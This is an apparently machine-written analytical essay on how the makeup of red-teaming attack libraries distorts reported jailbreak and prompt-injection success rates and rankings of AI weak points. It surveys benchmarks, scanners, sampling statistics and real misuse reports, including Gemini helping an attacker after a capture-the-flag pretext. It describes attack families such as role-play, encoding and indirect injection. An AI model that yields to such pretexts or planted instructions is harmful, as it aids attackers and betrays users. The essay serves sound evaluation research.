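# How the makeup of attack libraries skews conclusions about where AI systems are weak

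## Attack libraries and the claims drawn from them

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. Security teams have long done this to computer networks. AI developers, security firms and academic groups now do it to language models, mostly by sending them text meant to draw out something the developer wanted to prevent, such as instructions for making a weapon or a payment the account holder never asked for. Writing such text by hand is slow, so much of the work is automated. An automated suite takes an attack library, which is a stored collection of attacks (or of attack methods and the harmful requests they serve), and runs it against a system. It then reports each bypass, meaning each attack after which the system did what its safeguards should have prevented. The bypasses it finds depend on both how the system behaves and what the library contains.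 Developers use these reports to decide what to repair, so it matters how much of a report reflects the system and how much reflects the library.

For example, in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (May 2026), Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers had an AI agent test Llama Scout, a 17-billion-parameter language model from Meta. The agent had 68 goals, all involving harmful or biased content, along with three attack algorithms and five transforms, or ways of presenting a request. Two transforms gave the model a persona or a role to play, one translated the request, one encoded it in base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and digits), and one left it unchanged. The agent ran 674 attacks in about three hours, and the paper reports a success rate of 85%. Both persona transforms reached 100% and base64 reached 75%, and Dheekonda and colleagues conclude from this that persona-based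 transforms are "the most reliable attack surface". All three work at Dreadnode, a security firm that sells this kind of testing. SecurityWeek lists Spyglass, a tool for red teaming deployed AI systems, among Dreadnode's products.

That conclusion holds only if Llama Scout gives way to personas more readily than to other kinds of attack. The run cannot settle this, because it included only two persona transforms, one translation and one encoding from a catalogue of more than 450, and it did not test images, tools or documents that a model might have to read. The 75% for base64 is also hard to interpret. Requests with no transform did slightly better, at 80%, so the encoding seems to have hindered the attack. Dheekonda and colleagues take this as a sign of some robustness against encoding, and it may be. But *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that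 jailbreak transformations also make models less capable, and a model that cannot properly read an encoded request will fail to answer it whether or not it has any defence.

### Kinds of attack

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the user tries to get round restrictions on what a model will produce. In a direct prompt injection, the user adds instructions that override those of the application's designer. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page, email or shared document that the system reads while doing a task for a user, who is often the victim. Indirect injection works because language models take in instructions and data through the same channel. The entry point is the place where the hostile text arrives, such as the user's own message or the output of a tool.

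Attacks that work by the same mechanism form an attack family. In role-play, the attacker asks the model to adopt a character whose habits conflict with its safety training. Encoding a request or translating it into a less common language works differently, by keeping the request intelligible to the model but making it unlike the examples on which the model learned to refuse. NIST also lists automated searches for strings of characters that make a model more likely to comply, and attacks in which a second model writes and revises the attempts.

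An adaptive attack changes in response to the target, while a static attack is fixed beforehand. All three algorithms in the Llama Scout run were adaptive, so each persona success came from a persona combined with an algorithm that kept rewriting the prompt. Without any transform, the algorithms already reached 80% success.

### How a suite runs

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, compared four public tools and found that they share much the same design. A run starts from a list of seed prompts, which are plain harmful requests, such as asking for a phishing email. The tool then applies attacks that each rewrite a seed prompt or wrap it in other text. In a static library, all the final prompts exist before the run begins, whereas adaptive attacks generate them during the run, based on the target's responses.

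Next the suite sends the prompts and stores the responses. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that the length at which a tester cuts off the response could by itself change the success rate by up to 30%, and that earlier papers had not used a standard length.

A person, a rule that looks for certain words, or another language model then judges which attacks succeeded. Brokman and colleagues labelled more than a thousand responses by hand and found that the tools' own judges had error rates of up to 37% in detecting successful attacks. In the Llama Scout run, Moonshot AI's Kimi both wrote the attacks and judged the results. According to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dreadnode chose Kimi because models with stricter safeguards refuse to write attacks on sensitive subjects.

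Last comes the attack success rate, or ASR. For a harmful behaviour y, a target model f and N attack prompts x₁ to x_N, Mazeika and colleagues define it as

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where the judge c returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. This counts attempts. Many papers count goals instead, and treat a goal as reached if any one of many attempts succeeded. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how different the two quantities are. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1% and K at 392, which is the number of responses per request in one study they examine, the result is 98%. They also put 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak at all, to the model Llama 2 7B Chat, fifty times each, at a setting that makes its answers highly random.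 For 83% of the requests at least one response counted as a success. The study that had supplied the requests reported 31% for single attempts, though with a different judge.

The Llama Scout figures show how much such choices can matter. Of the 674 attacks, the results table lists 401 as full jailbreaks (59.5%), 20 as partial compliance and 253 as refusals. The headline figure of 85% matches a different count in the same table, 573 "findings", which appears to include every response that scored at least 0.3 out of 1. Only 421 attacks ended in full or partial compliance, so if each finding comes from one attack, at least 152 findings are responses that the table also counts as refusals. The table rates the same number of findings, 152, as "low" severity. The rates by algorithm are 96% for one algorithm and 100% for the other two, and no mixture of those averages 85%, so they must have a different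 denominator, probably goals.

### The main collections

Four libraries that recur in the literature are essentially lists of harmful requests. The oldest, AdvBench, has about 500 harmful instructions and 500 harmful strings of text. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, several American universities and Microsoft, has 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of which involve images. Its first release also included a comparison of 18 attack methods. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), by a group from the University of Pennsylvania, ETH Zurich, EPFL and Sony AI, pairs 100 harmful behaviours with 100 harmless ones on the same topics, so that testers can see whether a model refuses too much. It also includes a public store of attack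 prompts. StrongREJECT, which Souly and colleagues built at UC Berkeley, has 313 requests in six categories. Its judge scores an answer by how specific and convincing it is, and gives no credit for merely failing to refuse.

These lists are partly derived from one another. Of the 100 harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench, 18 come from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench or a related competition. About a tenth of StrongREJECT also comes from AdvBench, and Mazeika and colleagues modelled HarmBench's 200 standard behaviours on existing datasets, including AdvBench. Similar results for a model on two of these lists are therefore somewhat weaker evidence than they would be if the lists were independent.

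Two other collections test agents, which are language models that can use tools, against indirect prompt injection. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, University of Illinois, 2024) combines 17 user tasks with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases, so each attacker instruction appears 17 times. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, ETH Zurich and the firm Invariant Labs, 2024) simulates an office, a messaging service, a travel agency and a bank, with 97 user tasks and 629 security cases. It scores them with ordinary program code that checks, for example, whether money has moved, so an injected instruction cannot manipulate the scoring. AgentDojo was designed for others to add tasks and attacks, and it has grown to over 900 combinations of user task and attack, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

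Scanners are programs that package attacks and judges together. In *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) modelled their scanner, now associated with NVIDIA, on Nmap, which maps computer networks by sending packets and analysing the replies. Garak's "probes" send prompts and its "detectors" examine the responses. PyRIT is closer to a toolkit, in which a language model typically writes the attacks, sometimes over several turns of conversation. In *PyRIT*, Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) report that Microsoft's AI red team had used it in more than 100 operations. Giskard, from the company of the same name, tailors many of its attacks to a description of the system under test. The scanners differ greatly in what they send. In the versions of late 2024, Brokman and colleagues counted 3,947 prompts in garak and 190 in Giskard. Of garak's prompts, 2,852 fell into a category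 that mainly exploits biases about ethnicity, gender or religion.

### Four kinds of claim

Reports based on these tools claim that a system can be broken, that it breaks at a certain rate, that it is safer than another system, and that it is weakest at a particular point. These claims need different kinds of evidence, though they often appear within a page of each other.

One verified example is enough to show that a system can be broken. Chouldechova and colleagues call red teaming with this aim a type of "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism of success rates. In the Llama Scout run, one algorithm got the model to write a password-stealing browser extension without any transform. If the judge was right about what the code does, this shows that the model can be broken, whatever else the library contained. A run without a single bypass shows only that those attacks failed on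 that occasion, not that the system can't be broken. NIST warns that evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck could achieve.

A failure rate has to be defined over a population of attacks. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), from Microsoft's red team, value automation partly because testing at scale lets them estimate how likely a particular failure is. For one fixed prompt, testers can send it a thousand times and count the failures. For attacks in general, they have to specify which attacks to use, on which requests and in what proportions. Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to set this out as a threat model, with a criterion of success, a distribution of goals from which the requests are sampled, and the conditions under which the attacker works. They find that studies often skip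 this step. Without it, the 85% rate describes only 674 attacks on one model and can't be used to predict the rate for another 674.

A claim that one system is safer than another can tolerate some imbalance in the attack library, since both systems face the same attacks. Errors by the judge are a greater threat to it. Suppose that a system's true failure rate is α, and that the judge correctly counts a share TPR of successful attacks as successes but also wrongly counts a share FPR of failed ones. On average, the reported failure rate will be TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The reported failure rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successes than it wrongly counts for the first system and does the reverse for the second.

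The main subject here is the claim that a system is weakest against a particular kind of attack, such as role-play or encoding. This claim compares parts of the system's defences with one another, and developers use it to decide what to repair first. It is also the claim most exposed to the makeup of the library, meaning which kinds of attack it contains and how many of each. A family of attacks that is missing from the library cannot show up as a weakness, and one that appears only in two feeble examples will look like a strength. A fair ranking would put the same requests through every family with comparable effort, and would include enough examples of each that one poor example could not decide the result. The judge would also have to err about equally on all the families, which can't be assumed when only some attacks garble the target's answers. Dreadnode's run used several transforms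 within one set-up, which is more than many reports offer, but a single encoding cannot represent encodings in general.

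## The view that results reflect the library more than the model

A sceptic can argue that a pattern of bypasses usually reflects the tester's choice of attacks more than the system's behaviour. Hardly anyone defends the claim in quite that form, but much of the case for it is undisputed arithmetic.

### Weights and rates

Write w_k for the share of a library's attacks that belong to family k, and p_k for the rate at which the system fails against that family. Counted over attempts, the overall success rate is

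ASR = Σ w_k p_k

and family k's share of all the bypasses is

w_k p_k / Σ w_j p_j

where both sums run over all the families. The p's describe the system and the w's describe the library. Someone who sees only the total, or only the list of bypasses, cannot pull them apart.

A hypothetical system fails against 10% of role-play attacks, 10% of encoding attacks and 40% of injections, so injection is its weak point by a wide margin. Two testers each run 1,000 attacks on it, one with a library of mostly role-play attacks and the other with a library of mostly injections.

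| Attack family | True rate | Role-play-heavy library: attacks | Role-play-heavy library: bypasses | Injection-heavy library: attacks | Injection-heavy library: bypasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 10% | 700 | 70 | 100 | 10 |
| Encoding | 10% | 250 | 25 | 100 | 10 |
| Injection | 40% | 50 | 20 | 800 | 320 |
| All | | 1,000 | 115 | 1,000 | 340 |

In the role-play-heavy run, role-play supplies 61% of the bypasses and injection 17%. A team that ranks its repairs by number of bypasses will fix role-play first and injection last. With the injection-heavy run, the team will correctly start with injection, but the counts exaggerate the difference, since injection yields 32 times as many bypasses as role-play and is only four times as likely to succeed. The overall success rate also rises from 11.5% in the first run to 34% in the second, although the system hasn't changed.

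The failure rate for injection is four times the rate for role-play, so role-play will produce more bypasses whenever the library holds more than four role-play attacks for every injection. The role-play-heavy library holds fourteen for every injection. The closer two families are in their true rates, the less imbalance it takes to put them in the wrong order.

Human attackers produce the same effect when they favour one technique. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) had 48 master's students in Rome attack Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English, and labelled 1,364 conversations by technique. The impersonation and fiction family appears in 105 of the 185 successful conversations, more than any other family. But it also appears in 696 of the conversations overall, and its success rate of 15.1% is only slightly above the 13.6% for the whole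 set. Data poisoning, which here means slipping false premises or gradually worsening material into a conversation, has only 34 successes but a rate of 17.2%. The samples are too small to rank the two families by these rates, and many conversations carry several labels. Still, impersonation's large lead in successes comes almost entirely from its popularity with the students.

A much larger test both supports this argument and shows its limit. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests, using four families of attack. In three of them, a second model wrote the prompts by revising a prompt after each refusal, searching a branching tree of candidate prompts, or rephrasing the request persuasively in a single step. The fourth applied six fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play templates,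 to every request, so it accounts for 46,956 of the 66,954 attempts. The fixed disguises succeeded 0.17% of the time, compared with 3.0% for persuasion, 7.7% for repeated revision and 8.5% for tree search.

The success rate is 2.0% when all attempts are pooled, 6.2% when the static family is left out, and 4.8% when the four families are weighted equally. Nothing in the data favours one of these figures. Franco avoids the problem by publishing the counts for each family and comparing models only on the two families used against every model.

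But the ranking of families holds here, because the difference between static attacks and persuasion is too large for weighting to explain. Static attacks made up 70% of the attempts but only 6% of the confirmed bypasses. Part of the gap between those shares comes from how attempts are counted, since one tree-search attempt is a whole search while one static attempt is a single prompt. But even if all 80 static successes fell on different requests, the six disguises together broke only 1.0% of the requests, a third of the figure for persuasion.

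### Mixtures inside a family

The obvious fix is to divide each family's bypasses by the number of attacks in it. In the worked example, both libraries then give bypass rates of 10%, 10% and 40%, with injection the highest. The role-play-heavy library gives a less precise estimate for injection, since 20 bypasses in 50 attacks are consistent with a true rate from about 26% to 54%, but the error is no longer skewed in a particular direction.

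But a family is a mixture too. Suppose that 200 of the 250 encoding attacks in the role-play-heavy library are variants of one mechanism, which works 2% of the time. The other 50 are spread evenly over five different mechanisms, each of which works 42% of the time. The library then produces 4 + 21 = 25 encoding bypasses out of 250 attempts, so the reported rate for encoding is 10%. Weighting the six mechanisms equally gives (2% + 5 × 42%) / 6, or about 35%, which is close to the rate for injection.

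Both figures are correct averages. The 10% is how often the system fails when someone draws attacks at random from this library, and the 35% is how often it fails when someone picks a mechanism at random and then an attack that uses it. A developer who reads only "encoding: 10%" will consider encoding a minor problem, like role-play, although the system fails about two times in five against five of the six kinds of encoding.

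### Counting a family as broken

Some testers don't report a success rate and instead mark a system as vulnerable to a family of attacks if any attack in it succeeds. The size of the family then matters even more. If each attack has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one will succeed about 10% of the time in a family of 10, and about 95% of the time in a family of 300. A system that is equally weak against both families will usually appear vulnerable only to the larger one.

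Whether a model ever fails stops being informative once it has been attacked enough times. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack AI agents. They made over 271,000 attempts, about 21,000 per model on average, and all 13 models failed at least once. At that volume, even a model that failed once in a thousand attempts would be expected to fail about twenty times. The success rates still differed between models, ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that helped analyse the data, highlights both the failure of every model and the range of success rates in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

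The figures of 10% and 95% assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but real attempts seldom are. Three hundred light rewordings of one prompt can all fail for the same reason, so they count as far fewer than 300 separate attempts. Requests also differ in difficulty. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, testers attempted five hijacking tasks 25 times each against an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25. Some of the tasks must have been far harder than others, because if every attempt had the same 57% chance of success, 25 failures in a row would happen less than once in a billion times and the average would have been practically 100%.

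Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, build this variation into the formula. They let each request have its own chance of success and assume that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. The share of requests broken within N attempts is then, for large N, approximately

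1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. A small α means that many requests have a chance close to zero, and that extra attempts help slowly. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values which Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, the average chance per attempt is 9%. A hundred attempts then break about 74% of the requests, where the simple formula would predict more than 99.9%.

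Because α differs between attacks, their ranking can depend on the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that makes small random changes to the text did worse than a rival called ADV-LLM on a single attempt but better by 15 attempts. A library that stores one prompt per request for each method would therefore rank the two methods in the opposite order from a library that stores fifteen.

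### What a success rate estimates

In a position paper for the 2025 NeurIPS conference on machine learning, Chouldechova and colleagues, a Microsoft group, explain why such figures mislead. They start with medical trials. If 65% of the patients on a new drug are alive after three years, doctors care about that figure as an estimate of the survival rate in the wider population. A red-team success rate is likewise an estimate of something beyond the run that produced it.

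The threat model determines what that something is. Write s for its criterion of success, which gives the correct verdict on any response, and D for its distribution of goals. If the conditions are that a system L receives each request P once and unaltered, the quantity to estimate is

α = Pr[ s(L(P); P) = 1 ], with P drawn from D

This α is a success probability and is unrelated to the shape parameter used by Feng and colleagues. In a real test, the library's list of requests stands in for D, and an imperfect judge stands in for s.

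On this account, comparing two success rates is sound if two conditions hold. The first, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the underlying quantities. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another fails this test, however many patients take part. The second is measurement validity, which means that each figure accurately measures the quantity it stands for. Harmless items in a list of supposedly harmful requests would undermine it, and so would a judge whose error rates differ between the things being compared.

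The weighting problem fits this scheme, although the paper does not put it this way. Let v_k be family k's share of attacks under the threat model, and w_k its share in the library. The pooled success rate is off by Σ (w_k − v_k) p_k. If real attackers used role-play, encoding and injection equally often, the system in the worked example would have an overall rate of 20%. The role-play-heavy library understates that rate by 8.5 points, and the injection-heavy library overstates it by 14. Without a threat model, the v_k are undefined, so neither library can be called closer to the truth.

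The leading example from Chouldechova and colleagues concerns the number of attempts. An earlier study introduced Generation Exploitation, a method that leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings a model uses to pick its next word. The study reported a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for GCG, an automated search for strings of characters that weaken refusals. But for each request, Generation Exploitation drew eight responses at each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest. GCG ran its search for 500 steps and then got a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would also give GCG 392 tries, using the strings it found during its search.

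They then repeated part of the experiment, drawing 49 responses to each of 100 requests at every setting. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at almost all settings, but the rate for the best of 49 rose as the settings became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests and raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero. These effects cancel in an average over single responses, but a small chance per response becomes a much larger one over 49 tries. So the settings mattered mainly because the tester drew many responses and kept the best.

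The same reasoning casts doubt on comparisons between jailbreaks and plain requests. One large study gave each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per request but gave the plain request only one. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave plain requests 50 tries as well, the success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat reached 83%. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The judges were not identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that much of the jailbreaks' apparent power came from repetition.

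The 83% came from tests at a temperature of 2.0, a setting that makes the choice of each word far more random than in ordinary use. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) largely avoid this problem in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* by using a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. They sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B. When they sent each request once, none succeeded under any of three judges. After 100 tries each, a language model acting as judge counted half of the requests as successful, and a keyword rule counted all of them. Some of the responses were incoherent or off the subject, so even the 50% may be too high. Repetition also multiplies a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly counts one refusal in 200 as a success, independently each time, about 39% of requests will seem to succeed within 100 tries even if the model refuses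 every time.

Nguyen and colleagues also reversed a ranking of two attack methods by changing how many attempts each was allowed. On the model Vicuna, a method that keeps rephrasing the request beat a fictional framing called DeepInception by 32 percentage points, but it had generated up to 25 responses per request and DeepInception only one. When each was limited to five responses, DeepInception led by 50 points. The change also cut the rephrasing method from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

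These experiments show that the test procedure can determine the result. They are weaker evidence about the effect of the mix of attacks, since repeated sampling needs only a list of plain requests. The two problems occur together when a library allows some attack families more tries than others, for example dozens per request for an adaptive family and one for a static family.

Chouldechova and colleagues have also moderated their position. Their 2024 workshop paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, said that success rates "generally should not be compared across time, settings, or systems". Their later paper sets out when they can be compared.

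### Whether reporting each family is enough

A tester might reply that this is a reason to stop publishing pooled figures and instead report the success rate and number of attacks for each family, so that readers can apply their own weights. The tester is right about the pooled figure, because anyone who knows each p_k can calculate Σ v_k p_k for whatever mix of attackers they expect. A breakdown also shows differences that an average hides. CAISI's average of 57% covered tasks with very different success rates and stakes, from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program.

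Reweighting doesn't help with attack families missing from the library, because no choice of weights can recover a rate that nobody measured. But the possible effect of the gap can be bounded. Suppose the tested families give an overall rate r, and an untested family makes up a share v of what attackers send. The true overall rate then lies between (1 − v)r and (1 − v)r + v. If r and v are both 20%, the range is 16% to 36%. The ranking of weak points is even less certain, because the missing family could belong at the top or the bottom. Careful reports make the gap visible. Franco did not run the static family against Fable 5.1, a newer Anthropic model, and marks that cell of the results "not run", so readers won't mistake it for a measured zero.

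Breaking results down by attack family also leaves in place the bias from unevenly chosen variants. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested 36 variants of one encoding attack, which teaches the model an invented letter code through examples and then makes the request in that code. The variants differed in how many letters the code changed and how many examples preceded the request. On the model Mistral-7B, their success rates ranged from 0% to 81%, with a mean of 16%, and each of the 100 requests succeeded under at least one variant. Testing Mistral-7B with a library that contains only one of these variants could therefore give a success rate as low as 0% or as high as 81% for this attack.

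By the paper's definition, the six strongest variants leave all 26 letters unchanged, so the request apparently reaches the model in plain text. Those six average 66%, while the thirty variants that do encode something average 6%. Whether this model is judged weak against encoding therefore depends on whether the six are counted.

Maple and colleagues want papers to publish two further numbers. One is the share of requests that any variant breaks. The other measures how far the best variant is from typical:

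(best rate − mean rate) / best rate

For the 36 variants this comes to 0.80, which correctly indicates that 81% is exceptional. But the mean still depends on which variants the tester picked. Removing the six plain-text variants lowers the best rate from 81% to 28% but the measure only from 0.80 to 0.79, so the measure can't show that the 81% came from something other than encoding.

The number of rounds an attack is given makes a similar difference. In another experiment by Maple and colleagues, a second model rewrote each request using a role-play template. This attack succeeded against Mistral-7B on 19% of requests with one round and 53% with three. A table that lists "role-play" with a single percentage doesn't show how many rounds were used.

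Attack families may also differ in how hard their requests are. Chouldechova and colleagues raise this problem for risk areas such as crime or adult content. Nobody calibrates the difficulty of the prompts, so a system may face easy prompts in one area and hard ones in another. The same problem applies to attack families whenever each family comes with its own requests, as it does in many scanners. The *FAQ* for the scanner garak warns that scores from different probes cannot meaningfully be compared.

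The garak project has a partial remedy, described on its *Calibration* page. It runs each probe on a reference group of recent models and reports how many standard deviations the target is above or below the group's mean pass rate. A probe that defeats nearly every model then no longer makes one model look unusually weak. But this score shows where a model is worse than its competitors, so a model can score well while failing most of the attacks if the others fail them too.

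For users who want a single number, garak can also combine its results into a score from 1 to 5. The most important tier of probes counts twice as much as the next, and lower tiers don't count at all. According to garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation*, an unchanged system's score will change from one version of garak to the next, most likely for the worse, so users should compare scores only within the same version and configuration.

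### Comparisons between systems

If one system has a lower failure rate than another in every family, it will have the lower total under any weights, provided that both face the same library. Weights can reverse the order only when each system is stronger on some part of the library, as happens among current models. Over the two families that Franco ran against all three targets, Fable 5.1 had a higher failure rate than Opus 4.8 overall (8.2% to 5.8%) but a lower one on requests concerning child safety (5.0% to 10.8%). A large enough share of such requests would reverse the overall order. (A different attacker model wrote the prompts for Fable 5.1, so the two are not perfectly matched.) General tests of ability show the same pattern. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorted the questions of 54 benchmarks by subject and found that 29.5% of the pairs among 15 models changed order between science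 and the category of art and sports.

How much this matters in practice depends on how different the libraries are. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared the rankings of twelve models on four benchmarks and found almost no agreement, with a coefficient of 0.10 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Grok 4.20 was the least safe of the twelve on two of the benchmarks and the safest on AgentDojo. However, the benchmarks cover different kinds of risk, and a model can be good at refusing harmful requests and bad at ignoring planted instructions. The rankings may therefore disagree because each accurately measures a different ability. The disagreement is a reason to distrust any single safety ranking, but it gives only limited support to the view that results reflect the library more than the model.

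Model rankings look much steadier when two libraries are designed to test the same thing. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) ran three attacks with the requests from HarmBench and again with those from JailbreakBench. For two of the attacks, the rankings of models by success rate had a correlation of 0.96, and the best and worst models were the same under all three. Some agreement was likely because the two lists are partly related. Even so, the result counts against the broadest version of the sceptical view, because changing many of the requests barely changed the order of the models. The attack methods stayed the same, so the experiment does not show how a different mix of attack families would affect the rankings.

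## The view that a bypass is evidence of real weakness

Someone whose job is to find faults can accept all of this arithmetic and still consider it irrelevant. If an email makes a banking assistant send money to a stranger, and the same email works again when a colleague tries it, the assistant has a fault, regardless of how many attacks the library held or how its families were weighted. The other attacks the tester tried matter only to someone who wants to know the rate at which attacks succeed.

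On this view, red teaming was never meant to be a survey, and the sceptic is wrong to judge it as one. Chouldechova and colleagues themselves note that red teaming traditionally gathered qualitative information about vulnerabilities and effective attacks, and that people increasingly use it to produce numbers. Microsoft's red team argues in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that red teaming is not safety benchmarking, because benchmarks measure harms that somebody has already defined. For example, to explore whether a recent model could run scams, the team connected it to speech software and built a prototype of an automated scammer. Bug bounties follow the same logic, paying outsiders for each fault they find, however many attempts failed first.

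### What one bypass proves

The clearest cases come from ordinary software security. Microsoft's team found that a video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, which let a specially made video file reach the company's internal resources. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. Establishing the fault, its cause and its repair did not require a sample of attacks.

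A developer usually learns less from a bypass of a language model, which proves that a fault exists but does not locate it. According to the same team, after a prompt has drawn out a harmful response, the developer still does not know how likely that prompt or a similar one is to work again, why it worked, or which other strategies would have the same effect.

It also has to be reproducible, and many are not. After the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, the organisers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks. Many failed the second time on the very model they had broken, although at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. Some decline is to be expected when people try many attacks and keep the ones that succeed. Suppose that the attacks' chances of success follow the Beta distribution from the previous section, with α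 = 0.4 and β = 4. The average attack then works 9% of the time, and an attack that has worked once will work again with probability

(α + 1) / (α + β + 1) = 1.4 / 5.4 ≈ 26%

A single success nearly triples the estimate, so it is real evidence, but it is far from enough to show that the attack is reliable.

Errors by the judge matter more as systems get stronger. Suppose 1% of attacks on a system truly succeed, and the judge catches 90% of those but also counts 2% of the failed attacks as successes. In 10,000 attempts, the judge will report 90 real bypasses and 198 false ones. Anyone who wants to use a reported bypass of a robust system as proof of weakness therefore has to check it individually.

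### What attackers use

Holders of this view also argue that libraries contain the attacks a system will face in use, because real attackers reuse simple, public techniques. Much academic research has focused on gradient-based attacks, which use a model's internal calculations to find an effective prompt. These attacks are expensive and typically need full access to the model, and Microsoft's team found that basic techniques often work just as well or better. The team cites a study of 100 web pages that appeared to have evaded an automated phishing detector, mostly through crude tricks such as cropping or stretching a logo. The team reasons that most models are cheap to jailbreak, so attackers have little reason to pay for more elaborate methods.

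*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), by a group from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and other institutions, looked for jailbreaks in two large public logs of chatbot conversations, whose users had not been asked to attack anything. The researchers used GPT-4 to label the tactics in 16,854 prompts, which gave 105,438 instances in 5,688 distinct clusters. Role play, coded language and fictional characters were among the most common themes, much as they are in public attack libraries.

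But the many rarer tactics make it harder to argue that any library mirrors real use. One log contained 2,526 clusters and the other 3,903, so if the combined total counts each shared cluster once, the two have only about 740 in common. The study also found far fewer clusters in existing sources, such as 510 in a public collection of 666 jailbreak prompts. However, larger samples turn up more clusters, and the public collection has more clusters per prompt, so the difference in counts is weaker evidence than it looks.

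The sample is also biased, because the researchers kept only prompts that drew a harmful response from Tulu2-7B, a model with light safety training. It therefore leaves out tactics that failed on Tulu2-7B and includes tactics that work only on weak models.

AI developers' reports on misuse show what more determined attackers do. In January 2025, as TechTarget reported, Google described attackers who tried basic, publicly available jailbreak prompts on its Gemini models and failed. That November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described successes. Gemini refused to help an actor linked to China find vulnerabilities in a compromised system, but gave useful help after the actor claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a type of hacking contest. The actor then used the same pretext for phishing and for breaking into other software. An Iranian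 group posed as a student with a final project. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers often tell Gemini to act as a security expert, and classes this as a simple form of prompt injection.

These cases are good evidence that pretexts and personas can get past the safeguards of a live product. They do not show that the product is weakest against personas, because the reports give no count of failed attempts and cover only misuse that the developer noticed. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and calls them the most notable and novel ones. The label "persona" may also obscure why the safeguards failed. Google points out that the contest questions would have been harmless coming from a real contestant, so the underlying difficulty is that Gemini cannot check who is asking.

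### Libraries as records of past success

If people mostly save attacks that work, a family of attacks will grow large because systems keep failing against it. The makeup of the library would then be evidence of where systems are weak, and correcting for it would discard that evidence.

This can be put in the notation of the previous section. Let e_k be the number of times people tried family k in the past, and q_k the rate at which the systems of that time failed. If the library stores every success, family k will contain

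n_k = e_k q_k

attacks. A large n_k can therefore come from a high failure rate or from a lot of trying. Impersonation led among the students in Rome mostly because they tried it so often.

Many libraries do not grow in this way. The size of InjecAgent depends only on how many tasks and instructions its designers combined. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a report by the security firm Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute on an earlier public competition, describes a library built entirely from successful attacks. The organisers took up to five for each pairing of a target behaviour with a model. With 44 behaviours and 22 models, the maximum was 4,840, and the library has 4,700. Nearly every pairing must have supplied its full five, whether people had broken it ten times or a thousand. The cap balances the test, but it also removes the differences in the number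 of successful attacks that this argument relies on.

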